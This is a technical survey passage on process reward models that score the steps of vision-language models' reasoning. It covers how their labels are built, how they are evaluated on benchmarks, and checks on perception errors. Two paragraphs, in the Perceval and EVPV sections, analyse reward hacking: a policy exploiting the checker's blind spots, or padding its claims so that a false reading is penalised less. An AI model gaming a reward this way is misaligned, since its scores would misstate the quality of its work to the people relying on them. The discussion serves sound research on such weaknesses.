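When VisualPRM chose the best of eight solutions, InternVL2.5-78B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose 5.9 points, from 46.0% to 51.9%. The gain was 12.1 points on DynaMath, which tests whether a model can solve variations of the same mathematics problem, but only 0.7 on MMMU, which covers many academic subjects. The smaller InternVL2.5-8B gained 8.4 points on average, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 3.7.

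These gains are relative to a single solution. A majority vote among the same eight solutions needs no scorer at all, and it accounts for much of the improvement:

| Solver and number of solutions | Single solution | Majority vote | ORM | VisualPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, 8 solutions | 32.8 | 38.8 | 39.7 | 41.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, 128 solutions | 32.8 | 40.9 | 39.7 | 44.0 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6, 8 solutions | 29.5 | 33.2 | 35.8 | 37.5 |
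| MiniCPM-V2.6, 128 solutions | 29.5 | 35.5 | 38.2 | 40.4 |

For InternVL2.5-8B, the vote provides 6.0 of the 8.4 points. VisualPRM's own contribution is 2.4 points with eight solutions and 3.1 with 128.

The comparison with the ORM mostly isolates the effect of step labels, because Wang and colleagues trained both models on nearly the same data. For the ORM, they joined all the steps of a solution into one and gave it a single label for the outcome. VisualPRM beat the ORM by 1.5 points when choosing among eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, and by 4.3 points when choosing among 128. The ORM did no better with 128 solutions than with eight, possibly because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look convincing as a whole.

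Selection also depends on how the step scores are combined into one number. With eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, selecting by the average step score gave 41.1% in this comparison, by the lowest 40.4% and by the highest 35.9%. The highest score is a poor guide because most solutions begin with a harmless step that scores close to 1. It is more surprising that the average slightly outperformed the lowest score, since one fatal error among ten steps should barely change an average. But a scorer trained on continuation estimates may also give low scores to the steps after an error, so that an early mistake lowers many of the scores. Wang and colleagues also suggest that averaging smooths out mistakes in the individual scores.

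VisualPRM was trained on all steps, including those after the first error. Leaving out the steps after the first error gave slightly worse results, with a macro F1 of 61.6 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 40.6%.

VisualPRM's data has been less useful with a newer solver. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an ordinary PRM on version 1.1 of the data and used it to select among 16 solutions from InternVL3-8B, the successor to InternVL2.5-8B. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 54.96%, compared with 54.32% for a majority vote.

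They trace part of the problem to the model that wrote the continuations. If q₁ is the chance of success for that model, q₂ the chance for the model now solving the problem, and r the PRM's score, then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

More or better training can shrink the first term, but the second remains even if the PRM has learned its labels perfectly. To show the effect, Qiao and colleagues had the weaker InternVL2.5-2B continue partial solutions. The PRM's scores were too high on average, and the error was larger on a benchmark outside the training data. To correct this, they combined several scoring heads, gave more weight to those that fit held-out data, and then shifted weight towards the lower scores. This raised best-of-16 accuracy to 56.50%.

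### Using fewer and cleaner labels

Li and colleagues asked how much of the data a scorer needs. A random quarter of version 1.1 already gave 63.4 on VisualProcessBench with InternVL2.5-8B, against 65.1 for the full set. They concluded that noise in the labels limits training more than a shortage of examples does, and looked for a way to pick the useful solutions. Their selection score is

(p₊(1 − p₊) + 0.05) × R,

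where p₊ is the share of steps with a positive label and R is the average continuation estimate of those steps. The first factor favours solutions that mix correct and incorrect steps. The second favours solutions whose positive labels rest on many successes.

The chart solution would score only about 0.02, because all its labels are positive, which makes the first factor 0.05, and R is about 0.41. A solution with estimates of 0.875 for its first two steps and zero for its last two would score 0.26, about thirteen times as much. The formula therefore tends to discard solutions that may contain an undetected false step.

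With InternVL2.5-8B, the best tenth of the data by this measure gave 65.5, slightly more than the full set, while a random tenth gave 62.9. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached only 64.6 with the selected tenth, and matched the full set's 65.6 only with a quarter of the data. Both parts of the formula mattered. With InternVL2.5-8B and a quarter of the data, selecting by R alone gave 62.8, worse than choosing at random.

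Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *VRPRM*, filter single steps instead of whole solutions. They label a step wrong if its estimate is at most 0.125 and correct if it is at least 0.75, and they exclude steps in between from training. Stricter thresholds were harmful when every doubtful step had to be labelled either correct or wrong, and this method avoids that problem. It would exclude the step that misreads the bar in the chart question, which has an estimate of 0.25.

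Their scorer also writes an analysis of the whole solution before judging the steps. It was first trained on 5,500 step labels, with analyses from the large model Kimi-K2.6. Reinforcement learning on another 40,000 solutions then rewarded it mainly for high macro F1 on the step labels. In the 2026 revision of the paper, it scores 69.18 on VisualProcessBench, the highest among the models compared. EVPV-PRM, a scorer that checks claims about the image, follows with 67.46, then Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.13. VisualPRM scored 62.18 in the same comparison.

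The reinforcement learning mattered more than the additional data. When Chen and colleagues continued ordinary supervised training on the same 40,000 solutions, the score fell from 66.77 to 61.22. Without the written analysis, the final scorer reached 65.47. The analysis slows scoring to about 2.1 seconds per solution, compared with 0.4 for VisualPRM.

In best-of-8 selection, VRPRM raised the accuracy of InternVL2.5-8B on six benchmarks from 36.9% to 58.7%, while VisualPRM raised it to 43.0%. Better judgement of steps probably explains only part of such a large gap. VRPRM starts from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer model trained to reason at length, which may solve the problem itself and give higher scores to solutions that match its answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the different base models prevent a controlled comparison.

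They also note that nobody has checked their step labels by hand. A solution could enter the first training stage only if Kimi-K2.6's judgments matched every confident label. With up to three attempts per solution, 46.8% of the solutions containing a confident error passed this check and the format checks, compared with 82.8% of those whose steps were all labelled correct.

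## Labelling steps with a judge model: VL-PRM300K

In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) had a judge model check each step of about 290,000 solutions against the image, and they released the solutions as VL-PRM300K. They also sampled 16 continuations from every step so they could compare the judge's labels with continuation labels, which are assigned without reading the step itself, on the same solutions.

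### From a solution to its first error

GPT-4.1 wrote five solutions to each question. Ong and colleagues prompted it to give numbered perception steps, then numbered reasoning steps, then the answer, and discarded solutions that broke this format. A step's type therefore depends on its place in the solution. In the chart question, the two bar readings would count as perception and the subtraction as reasoning. Step 4 rereads a bar in the middle of the calculation, so it would probably count as reasoning even though it is partly about the image.

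A second OpenAI model, o4-mini, then checked the steps in order, wrote a short analysis of each and stopped at the first material error. Ong and colleagues discarded everything after that point. For the chart question, o4-mini should reject step 1, and the training sample would end there, without the correct reading in step 2 or the repair in step 4. VisualPRM's continuation rule, by contrast, accepts all four steps.

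Ong and colleagues used the continuations as a second check only on the 78,844 solutions that o4-mini had approved. They dropped 13,153 of these because the continuation labels disagreed with o4-mini. They kept every solution in which o4-mini had found an error, regardless of the continuations. They then trained two scorers, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to mark each step with a plus or a minus.

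### A dataset made mostly of puzzles

The questions come from six existing datasets. Ong and colleagues left out advanced mathematics to see whether the scorers would still help with it.

| Source | Content | Solutions | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | Abstract puzzles | 198,505 | 99.3% |
| CLEVR-Math | Simple arithmetic about objects | 25,477 | 39.8% |
| InfoVQA | Infographics | 21,750 | 17.6% |
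| AI2D | School science diagrams | 20,971 | 31.5% |
| DVQA | Charts | 16,175 | 26.2% |
| VQAv2 | Everyday photographs | 7,128 | 34.8% |

A RAVEN puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing, and the solver must choose the missing figure from eight candidates. o4-mini marked at least one error in almost all of GPT-4.1's solutions to these puzzles. RAVEN puzzles account for 68% of the solutions and 88% of the errors.

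The solutions contain 1.32 million steps, of which 17% are incorrect. Perception steps account for 86% of the errors, partly because they come first and o4-mini stopped at the first error, so reasoning errors that followed a perception error were not counted. About two thirds of all solutions fail in perception, and about a third of the rest fail in reasoning. The failure rate is therefore about twice as high for perception as for reasoning, although perception has about six times as many recorded errors.

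Since nearly every RAVEN solution is wrong, a scorer could do well in training by giving low scores to anything that looks like a RAVEN puzzle. Ong and colleagues also built a balanced set of 131,382 solutions, half of them free of errors, by removing most of the RAVEN data. But 96.3% of the remaining RAVEN solutions still contain an error, so the link between RAVEN puzzles and errors remains. In best-of-N selection, scorers trained on the balanced set and the full set had average accuracies within 0.7 points of each other. This test could hardly reveal whether a scorer marks down all RAVEN puzzles, because it compares solutions to the same question, and marking down the whole puzzle type would lower all their scores together.

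### Why the two kinds of label disagree

On solutions with an error, o4-mini's labels and the continuation labels agreed only about 20% of the time. Ong and colleagues trained scorers on each kind of label, and those trained on o4-mini's labels did better at selection. Raising the threshold for a positive continuation label from zero to 0.5 or 0.9 did not change this result.

The two methods could disagree this often even if both worked perfectly, because they measure different things. The judge model assesses whether a step is true, while the continuations test whether the right answer can still be reached from it. As with VisualPRM's labels, a continuation from a false step can reach the right answer by a lucky guess, and continuations from a true step can fail because the question is hard.

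RAVEN makes both cases likely. A model that guesses among eight options has about an 88% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. With a threshold of zero, continuation labels would therefore mark most false descriptions of a RAVEN grid as correct, and this is where o4-mini finds most of its errors. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude the lucky guesses but also reject many correct first steps, since GPT-4.1 seems to fail nearly all of these puzzles.

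None of this shows that o4-mini's labels are right, and Ong and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. Results on PuzzleVQA, a set of simpler visual puzzles, give reason to doubt them. *Vis2State* (2026) reports that o4-mini answered 85.7% of the PuzzleVQA questions correctly, but only 62% in its weakest category. Toh, Chia and colleagues (2025), in *The Jumping Reasoning Curve?*, found that perception was the main source of difficulty on these puzzles for o1, an earlier model in the same series. o1 had particular trouble with shapes and sizes, which make up most of a RAVEN grid.

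A judge may also trust the solution's description of the image instead of checking it. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which multimodal judges relied on the text of a response over their own perception. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tries to remove this bias by training with rewards that penalise it. Such a judge would miss the solution's misreadings of the image, while a judge that misreads the grid would report errors that aren't there. Without human labels, nobody can tell how common either mistake is in VL-PRM300K.

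Judging each step several times might make the labels more accurate. In text mathematics, *ScalePRM* (2025) compared a judge's labels with the team's own labels for 788 steps. A single check matched the team's labels on 76% of the steps, and a vote over several checks matched them on 89%. Showing the judge the reference answer produced a slightly worse scorer than voting did, because the judge tended to approve flawed steps in solutions with the right answer and reject sound steps in solutions with the wrong answer.

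The human labels in VisualProcessBench provide an indirect check on the judge model's labels. The 3-billion-parameter scorer reached a macro F1 of 61.9 on this benchmark, close to VisualPRM's 62.0, although its training data included no advanced mathematics. The larger scorer reached only 58.6.

### Judge, continuation and human labels in text mathematics

Zhang and colleagues had all three kinds of label. On ProcessBench, as described earlier, human labels trained the best scorer and continuation labels the worst. The order changes with the difficulty of the problems, which rises from left to right in this table:

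| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Judge model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, continuation labels did best. The scorer trained on them found 62.3% of the errors, while the one trained on judge labels found only 44.0%, probably because the judge had accepted too many wrong steps. On the competition problems of OlympiadBench, the scorer trained on continuation labels accepted only 41.3% of the flawless solutions, compared with 97.1% for the one trained on judge labels. Its training data had probably marked correct steps as wrong because all their continuations failed. The advantage that Ong and colleagues found for judge labels fits this pattern, since RAVEN is very hard for GPT-4.1.

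Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods, keeping a solution only if the judge and the continuations placed the error at the same step. This left about 40% of their 860,000 solutions. A scorer trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on judge labels for the full set. Their filter is stricter than the check in VL-PRM300K, which never tests the errors that o4-mini reports. If the 20% agreement refers to the location of the error, their filter would have removed about four fifths of the flawed solutions from VL-PRM300K.

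### Teaching a scorer to notice misreadings

Ong and colleagues built PerceptionProcessBench to test whether a scorer can catch perception errors. They started from PuzzleVQA, where each puzzle comes with a correct description of its image. GPT-4.1 then rephrased 1,000 of these descriptions and wrote a second version of each with one subtle mistake, such as a wrong colour or number.

The two scorers reached F1 scores of 66.8 and 70.3 on this test, compared with 46.8 and 56.3 for the models they started from. Ong and colleagues then retrained both without the solutions that contained perception errors, and both scores fell to 33.3. A scorer that approves every step gets the same macro F1 when half the steps are wrong (66.7 for correct steps and 0 for incorrect ones). The retrained scorers' training data contained no perception steps marked as wrong, and they accepted every perception step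 in the test.

The effect on final answers was much smaller. These are average accuracies on four benchmarks when the larger scorer chose among complete solutions:

| Solver | Single solution | Scorer trained without perception errors | Scorer trained on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0 | 51.5 | 54.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 47.7 | 52.5 | 55.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 51.3 | 58.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.0 | 62.9 | 63.4 |

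Removing the perception errors lowered scores by 0.5 to 3.1 points. The loss was smaller for the larger solvers, which Ong and colleagues attribute to their better perception. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a scorer that accepted every misreading in PerceptionProcessBench still produced 8.9 of the 9.4 points gained. One possible reason is that a misreading often leads to a strange pattern or an impossible answer later, which the scorer can reject without detecting the original mistake.

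The ablation also removed about 193,000 solutions, two thirds of the dataset, so it doesn't isolate the effect of perception labels. The amount of data alone probably mattered little, since the balanced set was also less than half the size of the full one. But the ablation left the retrained scorers with far fewer errors of any kind to learn from.

The errors in PerceptionProcessBench are synthetic, each made by GPT-4.1 as one plausible change to a correct description. A model that misreads an image may get several related details wrong or overlook an object. The test shows that the scorers learned to compare a description with a picture, but it may not predict how many real misreadings they would catch.

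### Scoring steps or whole solutions

Ong and colleagues tried selecting each next step from a set of candidates, averaging the step scores of complete solutions, and whole-solution scoring, in which the scorer treats a complete solution as a single step and gives it one score. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Solver | Scorer size | Step by step | Step averaging | Whole solution | Majority vote |
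|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3B | 51.3 | 52.7 | 54.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7B | 51.7 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3B | 51.9 | 52.2 | 54.5 | 53.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 7B | 52.1 | 52.7 | 55.9 | 53.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 3B | 56.9 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Gemma3-27B | 7B | 58.9 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 59.7 |

Ong and colleagues report that scoring whole solutions beats averaging step scores by 2 to 3 points. They describe step-by-step selection as consistently the worst method, but it is the worst in only four of the six rows. Neither step averaging nor step-by-step selection beats a majority vote in any row.

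The whole-solution column somewhat overstates the benefit of scoring whole solutions, because its figures match the better result on each benchmark from two scorers, one trained on the full dataset and one on the balanced set. With the full dataset alone, the lead over step averaging ranges from 0.7 to 3.0 points, and only Gemma3-12B gains more than half a point over a majority vote. Ong and colleagues suggest that their scorers reveal hidden reasoning ability in the larger solvers, but for Gemma3-27B a majority vote achieves the same without a scorer.

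Results from text-only mathematics may explain why step-by-step selection is weak. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared methods on 23 sets of problems. Choosing the best of six candidates for each step gave 71.6% accuracy, and choosing among eight complete solutions gave 72.7%. Raising the number of candidates per step to 20 didn't help. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Step-by-step selection therefore makes its first choices when the scores are least reliable, and it cannot revise them later.

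A better search can improve accuracy using the same step scores. In one comparison in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), a search guided by step scores reached 66.4% on MATH500, about the same as best-of-N selection at 65.8%. Adding a penalty term to the search raised its accuracy to 70.2%.

### Why VisualPRM gave the opposite ranking

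Wang and colleagues found that VisualPRM's averaged step scores beat an ORM that was trained separately on outcome labels. This seems to contradict the advantage of whole-solution scoring, but Ong and colleagues found that advantage by using one scorer in two ways.

Ong and colleagues therefore ran VisualPRM both ways on their own benchmarks. In their published averages, step averaging scored 0.7 to 1.2 points higher for three solvers and 0.6 lower for the fourth. Two of the averages for step averaging don't match the benchmark scores printed beside them, and recalculating them reverses which way scored higher for those two solvers. Neither way is clearly better for VisualPRM, which leaves open why one is better for the scorers trained on VL-PRM300K.

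One possible explanation is that the training solutions were cut off at the first error. The scorers were not trained on any later steps, so their scores for those steps may be inaccurate, and an average includes them. However, when Wang and colleagues trained VisualPRM on truncated solutions, its accuracy with averaging fell by only half a point.

A more likely reason is what the scores mean. The prompt instructs these scorers to judge whether the whole solution is correct up to the current step, and it states that one error invalidates everything after it. Averaging such scores favours solutions that go wrong late. Suppose a ten-step solution scores 0.95 on each of its first nine steps and 0.1 on the last, where it makes a fatal error. Its average of 0.865 beats that of a flawless solution that scores 0.85 throughout. The score after the last step would rank the two correctly, and scoring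 a whole solution requires nearly the same judgement. It is therefore less surprising than Ong and colleagues suggest that a scorer trained on steps can rate whole solutions.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the best way to combine step scores depends on the labels. For continuation labels, they recommend using only the last step's score, because that estimate already takes in the whole solution. For judge or human labels, they recommend the product or the minimum of the step scores. Their detailed results are less clear-cut, since a public scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's labels did no better with its last score (64.1%) than with the product (64.2%). Ong and colleagues averaged scores learned from judge labels and did not test the product or the minimum. Wang and colleagues tried the average, minimum and maximum of scores learned from continuation labels, but not the last score alone.

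The subject of the questions may matter too. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares outcome and process scorers trained under the same conditions on text. In mathematics, the process scorer beat the outcome scorer when both gave a score directly. Across 14 subjects, including law and health, these two did equally well, and the best results came from an outcome scorer that wrote out its reasoning first. Lee and colleagues blame noisy step labels and long solutions. If a scorer wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, a flawless five-step solution passes every check 77% of the time, but a flawless 20-step solution does so only 36% of the time. Process scorers also did especially badly on solutions that recovered from an error.

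Ong and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. Averaged over the six rows of the table, whole-solution scoring beat step averaging by about 1 point on MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, and by 4.4 points on the algorithmic puzzles of AlgoPuzzleVQA. VisualPRM's benchmarks were mostly mathematical. In *ViLBench*, Tu, Feng and colleagues used general vision-language models as both kinds of scorer and found that neither kind was better on every task.

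## Checking what each step says about the image: EVPV and Perceval

As the chart question showed, a PRM may approve a sound deduction from a misread image. *Grounding the Score*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which VisualPRM rewarded a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that was not in the figure. Low scores are just as hard to interpret, because the error may be in the reasoning or in the reading of the image. The team, which is based at Alibaba and did not develop the HRM or VisualPRM, proposes Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), a method that checks the reading of the image separately from the reasoning.

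### From a checklist to a reliability score

EVPV first prompts the policy to attach to each step the visible fact it relies on, such as "the first bar is 45", or to mark the step as not relying on the image. These claims form a checklist. A second model, the extractor, lists the facts it finds in the image, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. It receives the image and the question but no solution, and it runs once per question, so every candidate solution is checked against the same list.

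A program then compares the checklist with the list. A claimed number passes if it differs from the extracted one by less than 15% of the claimed value, and its support p is then the extractor's confidence. A clear claim with no match gets 0, and a claim the program cannot parse gets 0.5. The reliability of a solution with M claims is the geometric mean of their support:

r = exp[(1/M) Σ log(pⱼ + 10⁻⁶)].

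Finally, EVPV multiplies the reward of every step that reads the image by a factor between 0 and 1, called the gate:

g(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5))).

Steps without a claim keep their reward.

This check would miss the error in the chart question. The policy claims 45, the extractor presumably reads 40, and the difference is 11% of 45. Any whole number from 35 to 47 would pass. Suppose instead that the policy misreads the bar as 50 and corrects itself in step 4 as before. The extractor reads both bars correctly with a confidence of 0.95, so the three claims have support 0, 0.95 and 0.95. That makes r about 0.01 and the gate about 0.007. With plausible rewards from a step scorer that overlooks the misreading, on a scale from −1 to 1, the result is:

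| Step | Claim about the image | Reward before the gate | Reward after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First bar is 50 (false) | 0.8 | 0.006 |
| 2 | Second bar is 55 | 0.9 | 0.007 |
| 3. 55 − 50 = 5 | None | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | First bar is 40 | 0.8 | 0.006 |

The false reading loses its reward, but so do the correct reading in step 2 and the correction in step 4, because the whole solution shares one reliability score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a separate score for each step as future work. The subtraction from the misread number keeps its full reward, although steps like this motivated the method. EVPV does better at scoring whole solutions. To rank them, it rescales the step rewards to run from 0 to 1 and takes their geometric mean, which here falls from 0.91 to 0.58.

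The gate can also raise a solution's score when it should lower it. If the step scorer had detected the misreading and given step 1 a reward of −0.8, the gate would have moved that reward to almost zero as well. This would raise the solution's score from 0.53 to 0.58, even though the scorer and the extractor had both detected the error.

Long checklists weaken the penalty. One unsupported claim among three nearly closes the gate, but one among twenty, with full support for the rest, leaves it half open. A policy trained on this reward could therefore reduce the penalty for a doubtful claim by adding obvious ones, or by marking the doubtful step as not needing the image. In an audit of 1,780 steps, policies not trained on the reward failed to declare 5.9% of the steps that needed the image. The rate was 10.6% for InternVL2.5-8B and 1.2% for InternVL2.5-38B.

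### What the extracted facts contribute

Wang and colleagues trained an extractor and a step scorer, EVPV-PRM, both starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The scorer learned from 19,490 solutions in VisualPRM400K. On VisualProcessBench it reached a macro F1 of 67.5, against 62.0 for VisualPRM. The team then removed or damaged the evidence:

| Evidence available to the scorer | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and extracted facts | 67.5 |
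| Image and a caption instead of the facts | 63.4 |
| Image and an empty list of facts | 62.1 |
| Image and shuffled facts | 59.8 |
| Facts without the image | 54.9 |
| Neither image nor facts | 48.2 |
| Facts with some deleted ("drop-facts") | 35.8 |

With an empty list, the scorer is about as good as VisualPRM, so the facts seem to account for the improvement. Wrong facts lower the score more than an empty list does. The last row is puzzling because deleting some of the facts lowers the score by 32 points, while deleting all of them lowers it by five. A scorer that approved every step would get about 41, so the scorer probably stopped working normally in that test.

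In another experiment, the team randomly changed a growing share of the fields in the fact list. Macro F1 fell steadily for every scorer they tried, though only slightly when few fields were changed. This is good evidence that the scorers use the facts.

It is less clear that the gate matters for judging steps. The benchmark counts only whether a step passes, and the gate is always positive, so it can shrink a reward but cannot turn approval into rejection. The reported score still varies from 66.7 to 67.5 with the gate's threshold, which the published rule cannot explain. When Wang and colleagues attached EVPV to general judge models, they also put the extracted facts in the prompt. Scores rose by 0.7 points for GPT-4o-mini, 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.9 for Qwen3-VL-235B, most likely because of those facts.

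The gate can affect how whole solutions are ranked, and the team tested this effect with best-of-8 selection. Their published overall averages do not match the six benchmark scores beside them, so the figures below are recalculated from those scores.

| Solver | Single solution | VisualPRM | EVPV-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.7 | 45.1 | 46.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 41.1 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
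| InternVL2.5-38B | 48.5 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

Wang and colleagues report the largest gains on benchmarks that depend heavily on the image. But on the vision-only part of MathVerse, VisualPRM did better by more than six points with each of the two smaller solvers. The comparison does not include a majority vote, so it does not show how much the scorer itself adds.

### Perceval: penalising only the false words

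*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* introduces Perceval, a scorer that changes how the policy learns, whereas EVPV changes scores after the policy has finished writing. Perceval takes the image, the question and the whole response, checks each claim about the image against the image itself, and lists the exact strings that contain perceptual errors. If it finds none, it marks the response as correct.

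To train Perceval, the team collected Qwen2.5-VL models' answers to questions, mostly about finding small objects in large pictures. They had a stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, mark the false claims in those answers. The team built versions of Perceval with 3 and 7 billion parameters and used each to train a policy of the same size.

During training, a program finds the listed strings in the response and builds a mask m, which is 1 for every token inside a false claim and 0 elsewhere. Perceval then changes the GRPO advantage A of each token to

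A′ = A − λm|A|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The team chose λ = 0.1.

The correct answer to the chart question had an advantage of +1 in the earlier GRPO example. If Perceval flags "the first bar is 45" in that answer, the advantage for those words falls to 0.9, while the other words keep 1. Training therefore still makes the misreading more likely, but 10% less strongly than before. In a response with an advantage of −1, the flagged words get −1.1. Since λ cannot exceed 1, the penalty can at most cancel the credit that a false claim receives in a successful answer. Unlike EVPV, Perceval does not change the credit for the correct reading in step 2.

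The policies trained with Perceval beat those trained with plain GRPO in 14 of 16 comparisons, across eight benchmarks and two sizes. On V\*, a visual search benchmark, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.2% for the smaller policy and from 84.3% to 86.4% for the larger. V\* has only 191 questions, so these gains amount to six and four questions. MathVision scores rose by 3.0 points at both sizes, although the team used plain GRPO for the mathematics questions in training. The team concludes that better perception carries over to reasoning. On ChartQA, where one would expect the same benefit, the smaller policy gained 3.2 points but the larger lost 0.7.

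With the smaller policy, V\* accuracy rose from 81.7% at a penalty weight of λ = 0.03 to 83.2% at 0.1, then fell to 78.5% at 0.3, below plain GRPO. The team attributes the drop to the mask covering whole phrases, so that a heavy penalty also falls on harmless words such as articles and prepositions. The differences amount to between three and nine questions, so the best value of λ is uncertain.

Perceval can also correct answers after training. A program cuts the response just before the first false claim, and the policy continues from there. With up to 16 attempts, this raised the smaller policy to 89.5% on V\*, while a majority vote among 16 responses gave 85.9%.

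The team looked for reward hacking by tracking the share of responses that Perceval flagged during training. The share fell at first and then levelled off. The team argues that it would have fallen further if the policy had been learning to exploit Perceval's mistakes. However, the share might also have fallen further if the policy had really been improving, and it could have levelled off because the policy had already learned which errors Perceval misses. Human labels on responses from early and late in training would distinguish these cases.

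### PaLMR: comparing the reasoning with a caption

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PaLMR*, turn the visual check into a text comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a detailed caption of each training image, listing objects, attributes and relationships, without seeing the question. The caption serves as pseudo ground truth, meaning that training treats it as correct although no person has checked it. A language model that cannot see the image, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then reads the caption along with two responses. One is the policy's new response and the other a reference response that the base model wrote earlier. The visual score V is 1 if the judge prefers the new response and 0 otherwise. The reward is

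R = V × (0.9A + 0.1F),

where A records whether the answer is correct and F whether the format is.

A response that loses the comparison gets no reward, even if its answer is right, and a response that wins can still contain false claims. The chart solution with its misread bar could get the full reward if the reference were worse, and a flawless solution could lose if the judge preferred the reference. The judge's instructions also mention depth, creativity and level of detail, so V measures more than faithfulness to the image.

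Li and colleagues chose comparisons because judges were unreliable when they scored partly correct responses one at a time. On 100 responses to geometry questions, the comparisons agreed with human judgements more than 88% of the time. When the judge didn't write an explanation before its verdict, agreement fell to about 60%, and the policy trained this way scored 57.3 on MMMU, slightly below plain GRPO. Writing the explanations makes each training step 37.5% slower.

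The main experiments used 4,728 training questions:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PaLMR | Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-VL-8B, PaLMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 66.7 | 70.9 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| MMMU | 57.8 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| MathVerse, vision only | 45.9 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| MMStar | 66.0 | 67.1 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| MathVista | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 78.3 |

The largest gain is on HallusionBench, which tests for false claims about images, but this gain disappears with the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reference responses, which came from the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If the new policy beats these references in nearly every comparison, V is almost always 1 and the method becomes plain GRPO. Newer references might restore the benefit, but the team did not test this.

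Li and colleagues tested whether the visual score has to act as a gate. When they instead added it to the reward as a bonus or as one weighted part, the averages on four benchmarks were within 0.6 points of PaLMR's, and both versions did slightly better than PaLMR on MathVerse. They prefer the gate because accuracy rose more steadily with it during training.

### When the policy and the checker misread the image alike

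All three methods depend on a vision model to supply the facts, and that model may make the same mistake as the policy. If EVPV's extractor also read the first bar as 50, solutions with the false value would pass and those with the correct value of 40 would fail. Sampling more solutions would not help, since they are all checked against the same list.

| Method | Policy | Model that checks the claims | Where its facts or training labels come from |
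|---|---|---|---|
| EVPV | InternVL2.5 | Extractor based on Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL-235B, shown the correct solutions |
| Perceval | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL of the same size | A stronger model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| PaLMR | Qwen2.5-VL or Qwen3-VL | Qwen3, text only | Captions by Gemini 2.5 Flash |

The risk looks greatest for Perceval, whose checker and policy start from the same model. Perceval relies on the stronger model's labels to teach the checker what the policy misses, but reports no direct test of the checker's accuracy. PaLMR takes its facts from a different family of models. EVPV uses separate models for the policy and the extractor in its selection experiments, and the extractor learned from a much larger model that could use the correct solution to find the relevant facts. Wang and colleagues had people check the extractor's output for 534 questions, and they found that the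 image did not support 17% of the extracted numbers and 26% of the extracted relations, such as two lines being parallel.

None of these results measures how often a checker misreads the image in the same way as the policy. The corruption test can't measure this because random changes mostly make the fact list disagree with the solution, whereas a shared error makes them agree. One could test this directly by collecting misreadings that people have confirmed and counting how often the checker accepts them.

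Related work suggests that such overlap is common. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how much each model's prediction changed. Six vision-language models tended to ignore the blur on the same questions. The average rank correlation between models was 0.51 within a family and 0.37 across families, so a checker from another family would reduce the overlap but not remove it. But models that ignore the same part of an image may not give the same wrong answer. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), strong judges from three companies shared only 16% to 21% of their errors, although the tasks were research and coding, not reading images.

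Checkers may also trust a solution's description over the image, as noted earlier for judge models. EVPV's extractor avoids this because it never sees the solution. *TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses open questions for the same purpose. Its scorer asks another vision model "What is the value of the first bar?" instead of whether it is 45. Compared with prompting the model the scorer was built from, this raised F1 for finding the first wrong step from 17.2 to 26.4, but macro F1 over all steps rose only from 61.1 to 61.7. Using a stronger model to answer the questions had limited effect. A small version of the scorer reached 58.6 with answers from a 2-billion-parameter model, 60.7 with 8 billion and 60.3 with 30 billion. Open questions avoid suggesting an answer, but they don't correct any weakness in perception that the models share, and all of these models were from the Qwen3-VL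 family.

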